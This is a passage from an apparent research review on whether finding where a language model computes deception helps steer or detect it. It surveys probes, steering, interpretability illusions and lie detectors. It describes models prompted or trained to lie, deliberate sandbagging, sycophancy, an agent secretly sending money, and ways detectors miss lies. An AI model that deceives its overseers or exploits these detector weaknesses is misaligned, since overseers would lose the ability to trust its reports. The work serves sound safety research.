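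Trained edits at the selected heads still did slightly better than those at random heads on one measure, multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. The gap was smaller than with ITI. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have more to do with the model's knowledge than with the text it generates, but they say their results are not rigorous evidence even for that.

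The edits are less local than they sound, because only $b_h$ is restricted to the chosen heads. The vector $a$ reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit that writes at one head can still depend on information from the other 31. A stricter test would restrict both $a$ and $b_h$, and might show that some heads are better to read from, even if many work for writing.

An obvious follow-up to the experiment is to test whether a trained edit at randomly chosen heads also stops instructed lies. The search in *Can LLMs Lie?* chose its 12 heads by zeroing them, so it didn't have to infer where to intervene from where the model lies. Its result is therefore less exposed to the doubt that Hase and colleagues raised. But a trained edit at 12 random heads might have stopped the lies too, in which case the chosen heads would be special only as places where removal works.

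### Waking a pathway that the model doesn't use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way an edit can succeed at a place that has little to do with the behaviour. It can happen with patching along a direction, which copies only part of an activation from one run to another.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

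$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the network just returns its input. The third unit does all the work. The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter patches in activations from a run where the input was 5.

| What the patch copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
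|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly, even though neither of the units it uses contributes to the normal output. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the two runs. Patching along the diagonal splits this difference equally between the two units, so unit 2 goes from 0 to 2. Unit 2's value is doubled in the output, which adds the missing 4. An experimenter who looked only at the result would conclude that the network stores its input along the diagonal.

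The effect disappears when both units are copied in full. The plane containing units 1 and 2 has a second diagonal, along which patching *lowers* the output by 4. In the untouched network, the two diagonals always change together and their effects cancel out, so patching only one creates an effect that the network never produces by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, which is much smaller than the models this subject mainly concerns. The prompt describes Mary and John visiting a shop and John then handing some milk to someone, and the correct completion is "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer to shift the model toward "John", and patching along that direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Patching the whole MLP layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that, like unit 1,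 can't affect the output, the effect of patching along it fell to 13.5%.

A trained direction in the residual stream behaved differently. It removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average, and still removed 127.5% without the component that the relevant later heads ignore. Patching the full residual stream had a similar effect, removing 123.6%.

The illusion may also explain the result of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in the larger GPT-2 XL has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP layer. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. Such an edit can therefore install a new fact by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer had anything to do with the old fact.

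Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network shows that the definition depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that describing its hidden layer in rotated coordinates makes the diagonal the faithful direction and gives unit 3 a share in the illusory pair. They reply that in a real transformer, this rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

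Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid the argument over definitions by testing whether patching along the learned direction has a larger effect than copying the entire activation at the same place. In six small models, it did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For example, in a film-review task, copying the entire activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as changing the whole input did, while patching along a single learned direction there moved it 86% as far.

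They trace most of this excess to the training objective. The usual objective rewards a direction for changing the output as much as possible, so training favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally cancel. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the full copy, most of the excess went away. The difference between two averages, which is not trained, also stayed close to the full copy on most tasks.

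This is moderately good news for the deception experiments. Campbell and colleagues patched whole heads, and *Can LLMs Lie?* zeroed whole heads, so neither result depends on picking out part of an activation. Luikham steered with differences between average activations. But steering can push activations beyond their normal range, and a strong enough push could activate a dormant pathway too.

An overseer who only wants honest answers might not care which pathway produces them. The risk is that the original mechanism is still there, and an edit that outweighs it on the test questions may not outweigh it on a question that triggers it more strongly.

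### Where choosing well does help

Localised fine-tuning gives the best evidence that a well-chosen location improves an intervention. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained small changes at selected attention heads in three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They first trained a rescaling of every head's output, with a penalty on unnecessary changes, and picked the 3% of heads rescaled most. Then they discarded the rescaling and trained a fixed vector to add to each chosen head's output.

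To test whether the choice mattered, they ran the second step on other sets of heads. These are the results on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, with the average over all three tasks they used in the last row:

| Model | No training | Random heads | Heads with the best probes | Heads chosen by LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% |
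| Llama 2 13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Average over models and tasks | | 69.4% | 71.9% | 73.4% |

Choosing heads well added 11.5 percentage points in Llama 2 7B but only 2.4 in Llama 2 13B. Most of the improvement came from the training, since training random heads produced 61% to 91% of it. On a task about family relationships, random heads in Llama 2 13B did slightly better than the chosen ones (90.7% against 89.7%).

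The heads were also specific to the task. Using heads selected for a different task lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2 13B it could be worse than using random heads.

LoFiT seems to contradict Wang and Veitch, possibly because the two used different tests and different edits. LoFiT's advantage over random heads appears in multiple choice, where Wang and Veitch also found a slight advantage. Yin and colleagues also evaluated LoFiT on written answers, but did not test random heads there. LoFiT adds the same vector for every input, while Wang and Veitch's edit varies in strength with the activations.

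The results suggest that location matters less as the intervention becomes more flexible. ITI, which adds a vector without optimising it, worked far better at selected heads than at random ones. A trained but constant vector worked somewhat better at selected heads, and a trained vector with adjustable strength worked about equally well at selected and random heads. The comparison is only suggestive because it spans studies with different models and scores, but the pattern is plausible, since training can adapt an intervention to a poorly placed head in a way that a fixed method can't.

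Zeroing, the least flexible intervention, also has clearly different effects depending on the location. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) located three attention heads involved in recognising abstract relations in Gemma 4 26B. In both the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models, zeroing the three most important heads reduced accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, by more than zeroing three random heads did.

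Zeroing heads can also improve a model. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for up to three heads whose removal improves a model's performance on a task. They scored every head on one set of examples, tried combinations of the ten best, and tested the best combination on new examples. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, zeroing the chosen heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. The gains for eleven other pairs of model and task were between 1.3 and 6.3 points.

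An overseer would want to do something similar with deception, removing a few heads to make the model better behaved. Nguyen and colleagues also give a reason to expect that this would harm the model's other abilities. They analysed a simple attention model trained on two tasks, with one input that should be ignored for the first task and used for the second. They proved that training can concentrate this input in one head, even when the model ends up as good as it can be on the two tasks combined. Removing the head then helps the first task and harms the second. If some feature should likewise be ignored for honesty but used for writing fiction, removing a head could make a model more honest and worse at stories.

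How researchers choose the heads also matters. Nguyen and colleagues chose theirs by trying the intervention itself, which is more reliable than choosing heads by how much information they carry. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) ranked heads by how well their outputs predicted which answer the model was leaning towards, with correlations of up to 0.969, but intervening on the best predictors did not consistently work better than intervening on random heads.

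There may sometimes be no small set of heads to intervene on. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) looked for a signal that a model's answer is more or less likely to be right than its confidence suggests. Capturing 80% of that signal took 526 of the model's 960 heads, and the top 48 held only 15.8%.

Localised fine-tuning also changes the model, so a map of which components matter can become outdated during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which components will matter after an update. LoFiT selects its heads through training, which may partly explain why it did better than probes.

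### Prompts, whole-model training and any old layer

Locating heads takes extra work, so an overseer would want to know whether intervening on them works better than methods that skip this step, not just better than intervening on random heads.

Prompting takes the least effort of these methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and steering with internal directions did worse than both. The same kind of direction was among the best tools for detecting a concept, so knowing where to find a concept helped more with detecting it than with controlling the model's output.

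Better training has since closed much of the gap between steering and prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs in Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and prompting still did better, but by much less. When the goal was to suppress a concept, steering also withstood hostile prompts that defeated written instructions. This matters for deception because a user can't tell a model to ignore a vector that the developer adds to its activations, as they can with instructions. However, the improvement came from a better training objective rather than a better choice of where to intervene.

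Neither comparison was about honesty. The closest equivalent for hidden misbehaviour is Niyigaba and colleagues' work on sandbagging. In that work, knowing which heads were involved usually helped retraining, but a simple change to the input usually worked just as well.

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT's effect on truthfulness with that of two efficient fine-tuning methods that don't choose heads: LoRA, which trains a small update to the weights, and RED, which rescales and shifts activations throughout the network. The middle column below gives the scores for Llama 2 7B's written answers to TruthfulQA, calculated as truthfulness times informativeness. The last column gives the chat version's average accuracy on three unrelated tests after training, to show whether it kept its other knowledge.

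| Method | Chooses heads? | Truthful and informative | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | | 33.1% | 60.0% |
| ITI | Yes | 42.6% | 56.9% |
| LoRA | No | 56.6% | 58.8% |
| RED | No | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| LoFiT | Yes | 58.9% | 60.5% |

LoFiT, which uses the location, did not make the model more truthful than RED did, but it was the only method that didn't lower the average on the other tests. It also trained only about 12,000 parameters, compared with 262,000 for RED and 4.2 million for LoRA. Avoiding side effects is an advantage if control means changing a behaviour without broad damage. However, this advantage may come from the small size of the change and not from the choice of heads. Yin and colleagues didn't measure the side effects of an equally small change at random heads, which would show whether the choice of heads mattered.

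The choice of layer has stronger support than the choice of head. In *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, steering reduced lying only at the layers where the true-or-false direction rotates. *REAL* (2025) ranked layers by how well their heads separated desired from undesired behaviour, on tests that included hallucination and resistance to being shut down. Steering the top five layers consistently raised or lowered the target behaviour, while steering the five lowest-ranked layers had weaker and less consistent effects. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers models towards correct reasoning, chose layers by how much their heads contribute to the output. Steering those layers gave the best or near-best accuracy in both models tested.

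Steering at an arbitrary layer is a poor strategy, but a researcher can choose a better one without a theory of where deception happens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so she can try steering at each one and keep the best. Hase and colleagues found that, for editing facts, choosing a layer based on the results of earlier edits worked better than tracing each fact to a layer.

Localisation doesn't reduce the data needed either. As Wang and Veitch point out, the truthful and false answers that ITI uses to find its heads are the same data a developer needs to train a model to prefer the truthful ones. A developer with enough labelled lies to locate lying could skip the search and use those examples to train an edit at randomly chosen heads. None of the deception experiments described so far has compared the two approaches on the same lies.

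## Why can deception be detectable at a place where it cannot be controlled?

Trained edits at randomly chosen heads often worked as well as edits at the heads with the best probes, and Luikham's best steering directions came from a token where a probe did barely better than guessing. This can happen because a probe can use any direction along which activations vary with the label, but steering works only if later layers respond to the direction, and nothing in a network's design guarantees that they will.

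### A push in the wrong direction

Suppose an activation consists of just two numbers. The first is +1 when the model is about to lie and −1 when it is about to tell the truth. Later layers use only the second number to produce the answer. Earlier layers set both numbers together, so a probe that reads the first is always right. But if an experimenter changes the first number from +1 to −1, the model still lies.

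In practice, the two directions are rarely at exact right angles. Let $d$ be the direction that detects the lie and $u$ the direction that drives the output, both of length 1. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation moves the output by

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,(d \cdot u) = \alpha \cos\theta$$

If the cosine between $d$ and $u$ is 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees), a push along $d$ moves the output only 12% as far as an equal push along $u$. If the answer flips once the output has moved by 3, a push of length 3 along $u$ is enough, but a push along $d$ must have length 3 / 0.12 = 25. That longer push has a component of about 24.8 perpendicular to $u$, which may disturb anything else the model is doing, so the text may become incoherent before the answer changes.

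Training a probe doesn't steer it towards $u$ either. Suppose lies and honest answers differ by 3 on average along the axis that drives the answer, but individual cases vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 3. Along an axis that later layers ignore, the averages differ by only 1, but the standard deviation is 0.2. The ignored axis alone gives an AUROC of almost 1.0, and the useful one about 0.76. For normally distributed activations, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance:

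$$w \propto \left(\frac{3}{3^2},\ \frac{1}{0.2^2}\right) = (0.33,\ 25)$$

It gives the ignored axis 75 times as much weight as the other axis. The plain difference between the averages, (3, 1), points mostly along the axis that matters.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from approximately the best classifier to the difference between averages, and compared pushes that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. On TruthfulQA, the best probe moved the preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference between averages did. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or review sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best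 probe was. For sentiment, though, the best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages.

Steering with that difference isn't always reliable. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The difference between averages separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and introduced refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of several separate probes scored 0.530.

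### The useful direction changes with the text

A single fixed $u$ is a simplification. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small push $v$ into three factors:

$$\text{change in concept} \approx \sigma_p(Jv) \times \sigma_p(r) \times \text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

Here $Jv$ is the change that the push makes to the token scores, and $r$ marks the tokens that express the concept. The subscript $p$ means that each token is weighted by its current probability. Capacity, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how much the push changes the scores. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, is low when the concept's tokens have almost no probability or already have nearly all of it. Alignment, the correlation, is whether the scores move in favour of the concept.

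The tests covered 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in roughly 1% of the available dimensions. Low capacity cut the effect of a push by 84%, low responsiveness cut it by 95%, and low alignment could make the push suppress the concept. If the same holds for deception, an honesty direction will have little effect at a point where the true answer is no longer one the model might give.

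The effect of a push also depends on where in the text it occurs. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards "green" at the earlier word "green" had an estimated 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as one at the last token. The last token had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

Shafran and Geva also found a partial fix, which was to train probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most influence on the output. Steering with these probes scored 17% to 118% better than steering with ordinary ones, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently relied on directions that later layers mostly don't use. Steering with the restricted probes often only matched steering with the difference between averages, so the restriction mainly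 corrects a fault in probes and doesn't offer a new level of control.

### Knowing that Norlandia doesn't exist

The cosine of 0.12 comes from Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B, which is below the medium range, about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. They wanted the model to refuse to answer about the invented ones, so the study concerns hallucination, not deception. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented from real entities perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

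Detection and control can be compared using two directions built from the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The detecting direction favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction favours words such as "cannot" over words such as "Yes". The angle between them was about 83 degrees, a cosine of about 0.12. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of 0.02, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. The difference between average activations for invented and real entities also detected perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

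When the behaviour was output format, one direction could both detect and control it. Gemma always wrapped its JSON, a standard data format, in code-fence marks. A direction favouring JSON's opening brace over the fence distinguished clean JSON from fenced JSON, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence every time. None of 100 random directions did. This is probably close to the easiest possible case, because the choice comes down to one token.

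Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detecting direction for invented entities 15 degrees towards refusal. This raised its cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37, so in the two-dimensional picture the same push should move the output three times as far. The refusal rate on 30 questions about plausible inventions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

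However, the 13% is the rate with no push at all. Only a smaller test, on 20 invented entities, compared different directions at the same strength:

| Direction added | Invented entities refused |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Detecting direction | 85% |
| Rotated 15 degrees towards refusal | 90% |
| Only the part of refusal at right angles to detection | 80% |

These results show that pushing helps but give no real evidence that the rotation does, since the rotated direction beat the unrotated one by a single answer. They also fit the simple geometry badly. If the refusal direction were the true $u$, the last row should be far better than the second, but it is slightly worse. The words Galeone and colleagues chose for "refusal" may not capture the direction that the later layers respond to.

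"Does Locating Deception Inside a Medium-Sized Language Model Help Control It?" warns against using the cosine between the detection and control directions to predict whether a behaviour is controllable. A detector for output format built from average activations is also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls format, yet format is easy to control. Llama 3.2 1B has a similar angle between detection and refusal, with a cosine of 0.20, but refuses questions about invented entities without help. Many different directions can detect the same thing, so the angle depends heavily on which one the researcher builds.

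### Lies that were readable but not writable

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) ran a more direct test on lying. It took the average difference between lying and honest runs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, then added it while the model answered honestly and subtracted it while the model lied. Adding it produced a plausible lie in 0 of 8 cases, and subtracting it restored the truth in 0 of 8.

Under the first scoring rule, adding the direction scored 8 out of 8 because any answer without the correct word counted as a lie. Nyoma then read the outputs and found that the model had replaced Mercury with "Harmony" and Everest with "Snowfall", which would not deceive anyone. Under the strict rule, an answer counted as a lie only if it contained a specific, believable falsehood.

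The test made only eight attempts, on a very small model. All eight failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, since $0.69^8 \approx 0.05$. The lying prompts shared a template that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The direction may therefore have encoded fiction rather than lying, which would explain "Snowfall". A direction taken from a differently worded bluffing game worked no better.

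The shared template can't explain all of the detection, because probes trained on one kind of prompt also recognised lies told under the other. Their average AUROC was 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 across families. But Nyoma's own results don't establish that lies are always detectable but not controllable. In a small GPT-2 model trained to lie after a trigger, steering raised the number of true answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20, averaged over three runs. Steering worked far better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama in *Can LLMs Lie?*, so its complete failure in Qwen may be due to the model's size or a poor steering direction.

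Some detectors don't even supply a direction to push along. Nyoma's main detector, residual rank, measures how much of a layer's activation pattern remains after removing its eight strongest components:

$$\text{residual rank} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}$$

The $\sigma$ values are the strengths of the components, in descending order. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question in all 40 pairs. Longer prompts can also raise residual rank, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the difference remained when Nyoma matched the lengths. An overseer could use residual rank as an alarm, but couldn't learn from a high value what to add to or subtract from the activations.

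### Recognising a finished act and predicting the next one

Detection and control can also depend on different moments in the text. A probe trained on completed lies is fitted to activations recorded once the lie is already there, while prevention depends on what happens before the lie is written.

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, compared two kinds of probe in four reasoning models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They studied six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document, but not deception. They resampled from the end of each sentence of the reasoning to estimate how likely the behaviour was, then trained the first kind of probe to predict that likelihood from the activations. These probes identified the likelier outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained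 only on final answers were clearly less accurate for every behaviour, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning neared its end. Some gap is unsurprising, since the second kind was not trained on activations from the reasoning.

Kortukov and colleagues then used the predictive probes to control the model without changing its activations. The model writes ten candidates for its next sentence, the probe scores each one, and the software keeps the best. In Qwen3-14B, this cut sycophantic verdicts from 69.8% to 33.3%. The software changes the text that the model continues from, so the method works even if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the direction causes the behaviour. The method is also slow, and conventional steering was usually stronger in the largest model, QwQ-32B.

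### Readable in many layers, changeable in a few

Glover makes the most specific claim about deception and depth, reporting in his newsletter that deception could be detected across 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but that steering worked in only 3 to 9. He tested three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B in 48 scenarios that gave them an incentive to hide a fact, such as a defect in a battery. The direction used to detect deception was the difference between average activations over deceptive and honest answers.

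Steering along the same direction gave strong control within the narrow band of layers. When the prompt explicitly ordered the models to conceal the problem, they answered honestly in 0% to 7% of cases. Steering raised this to between 77% and 99%, while adding a written request for honesty achieved only 1% to 11%. Steering also had to be at the right strength. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a setting of 1.2 produced honest answers, but 2.0 produced repetitive nonsense.

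The newsletter links to a full paper on the website of Glover's company, but there seems to be no journal or preprint version. The newsletter doesn't say how accurate a probe must be for a layer to count as readable, or how large an effect must be for the layer to count as changeable, and different cut-offs could change both counts considerably. It also mentions no comparison with random directions, so the layer counts are best treated as a lead for others to check.

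Deception could plausibly be detectable at a layer where it cannot be controlled. A lie can remain readable in the residual stream long after earlier layers have determined it, but steering has to happen before the layers that use the information, and at a depth where the direction already has the meaning it has in later layers.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) provides a partial independent check on Llama 3.1 8B. Deception was almost perfectly detectable on the training data from layer 11 to layer 20, and steering worked best at layers 11 to 15. For sycophancy and for recognising high-stakes situations, steering worked best at layers 6 to 10, nine or ten layers before the best layer for detection. This supports the idea that the best layers for detecting a behaviour differ from the best layers for changing it, but it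 doesn't settle how narrow the range of layers where steering works is. Bajwa and Poesio chose the five-layer width rather than measuring it. They first steered one layer at a time, found that the effect spread over neighbouring layers, and then picked the five consecutive layers with the largest total effect.

Steering towards deception made the model more likely to judge an honest transcript deceptive, but when the model wrote its own replies to unfamiliar prompts, their deception scores moved by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. An overseer who relied on the first result would think she had found a way to control deception, when she had mostly changed how the model judged text.

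### Tests that can tell the two apart

Neither a probe's accuracy nor the angle between two directions can establish control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together are a stricter test than either alone, but much depends on how researchers carry out the steering. Four checks are especially informative:

1. Compare the direction with random ones that disturb unrelated text equally, not just with random ones of the same length.
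2. Score what the model finally writes and, for honesty, count a success only if the true answer appears.
3. Remove the direction and see whether the behaviour survives. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, while removing it never completely erased the model's representation of that language. A direction can be a good control without being the only route to the behaviour.
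4. Use the steering direction as a detector. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction controlling format detected it almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. A direction that fails this check may still steer well, but the overseer then needs a separate probe to tell her when to use it.

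## What does location add to oversight that reads a model's internals?

A detector can be useful even if nobody can use the direction it reads to steer the model. Whether the overseer also needs to know where the model computes its deception depends on how she uses the detector's result.

### Watching a model, auditing it and training it

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explains that a monitor on a model in use is meant to detect worrying behaviour and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. A signal that reliably accompanies deception is enough for this. If a bank's assistant is about to deny that there is a fee when it has just read about one in the customer's file, the software has to hold back the reply, regardless of which layer produced the denial.

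An auditor, who examines a model before release, may need to support a stronger conclusion. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one auditing tool among several, and a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could still be useful for that. The strong hope is that a detector can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. A signal that only correlates with lying can't support such a claim, because it could be absent for reasons unrelated to the model's beliefs. An auditor who knew which computation produces lies about the model's goals could examine it directly, though she would still have to rule out another computation that produces the same lies.

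Developers can also use detectors during training, to find and repair tasks that reward cheating or to discourage the attempts that a detector flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests the second use with activation probes and language-model judges. It also includes artificial monitors, made by randomly flipping true labels so that the monitors are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. These monitors don't look at the model, but they fit into the same procedure because training needs only the verdict. A detector may stop working if a model is optimised against it, because the training changes the behaviour the detector has to recognise (*hacktrace*, 2026).

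### The 2025 probes for strategic deception

Cooney and colleagues took one of their detectors from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted the same true statement as its reply in both cases, so the training data contain no lies. They trained a linear probe on activations after layer 22 of 80 to distinguish the two cases. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so at every token used, the statement could still have ended truthfully or falsely.

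The researchers then applied the probe to replies that Llama wrote itself. In some, it played a character with a reason to lie; in others, it reported to its manager after trading on a confidential tip; and in others, it deliberately failed questions about dangerous science. The AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that 1% of ordinary chat replies would exceed, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

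GPT-4o did about as well as the probe from the text alone, because the deception was blatant. The probe also seemed to respond to the subject of deception. Honest replies in situations where lying would have been advantageous scored much higher than ordinary chat, often above the threshold. In one role-play, an employee's admission that he had exaggerated his part in a project scored at the very top of the range for ordinary replies. Of 9,994 ordinary replies, one of the two that the probe scored as most deceptive was a response to a request to edit the word "Appoint" incorrectly. The model had changed it to "Banana".

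Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, while the paper describes setting it from whole replies. When they set the threshold as the paper describes, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

### Choosing a layer is weak localisation

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose layer 22 because probes there did best on the role-play scenarios in a slightly earlier Llama. This locates deception only in the sense of showing where one kind of probe can best read it, which doesn't establish where the model computes it. Layer 22 also falls within the range, layers 19 to 23, where Campbell and colleagues saw the true-or-false direction reverse in an older Llama with the same number of layers. That overlap may not mean much, because for most of the test sets the choice of layer made little difference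 to how well the probe separated deceptive from honest replies.

The choice of layer made a great difference to the alarm. Two layers later, the probe still ranked the replies fairly well, but at the 1% threshold it caught almost none of the insider-trading lies. The scores of deceptive replies had probably moved relative to those of ordinary chat, which set the threshold. It would be odd if the deception itself had vanished from the network in two layers. An overseer who concluded that deception was located in the better layer would have mistaken a calibration problem for evidence of location.

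The direction a working probe uses may also be one of many. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. A detector can use any of them, and most could be unrelated to how the model produces its answer.

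### Four detectors and 13 organisms

Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on models trained to lie. Testing this requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. The researchers surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold such beliefs, so the models' denials might be sincere or only reflexes.

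They therefore trained 13 organisms on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine "allée", so the belief affected its answer to a question that wasn't about gender. The organisms also mention their secret in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The researchers kept only the lies where this reasoning showed the belief.

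They tested four detectors. The first is the 2025 probe, retrained for each model. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the model's activations at its yes or no answer when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The third uses only the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions that follow its reply. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

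| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the chain of thought | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge's lead comes partly from the test's design, which included a lie only if the chain of thought revealed it. The prompted lies covered 31 models. On four that answer directly, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, the judge had no reasoning to read and scored only 0.52 to 0.60, while the 2025 probe scored 0.74 to 0.84. Reading internals clearly helped there, and it may soon help in more places, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

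The other detectors failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. The 2025 probe still scored 0.50, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the secret was prompted or trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the trained one.

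Part of the drop also comes from the threshold, which was set on ordinary chat. On the organisms, the 2025 probe had an AUROC of 0.75, well above chance, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. It ranked many lies above honest answers, and the threshold was in the wrong place to separate them. An auditor with some honest answers from the same model could set a better one.

### Probes that read six layers at once

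Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes that read six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the network, instead of choosing one. The training data was their FIBS dataset, which has equal numbers of honest and false replies. One of the probes is a small transformer that reads across layers and tokens. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it has 7.6 million parameters, compared with a total of about 31,000 for simple linear probes at the same six layers. To score a reply, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with "Yes." as the answer and once with "No.", and take the difference between the two scores. The subtraction removes the part of the score that does not depend on the answer.

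In one of their tests, probes monitored agents during long tasks. Some agents had secret orders to do something extra, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger while repaying the user's friends. With Qwen3.5 27B as the agent, the best probe flagged 74.7% of the steps from the first hidden action onwards, at a threshold that flagged 1% of other steps. The steps before that action counted as honest even though the secret orders were already in the prompt, so recognising the orders would not have been enough to tell the steps apart.

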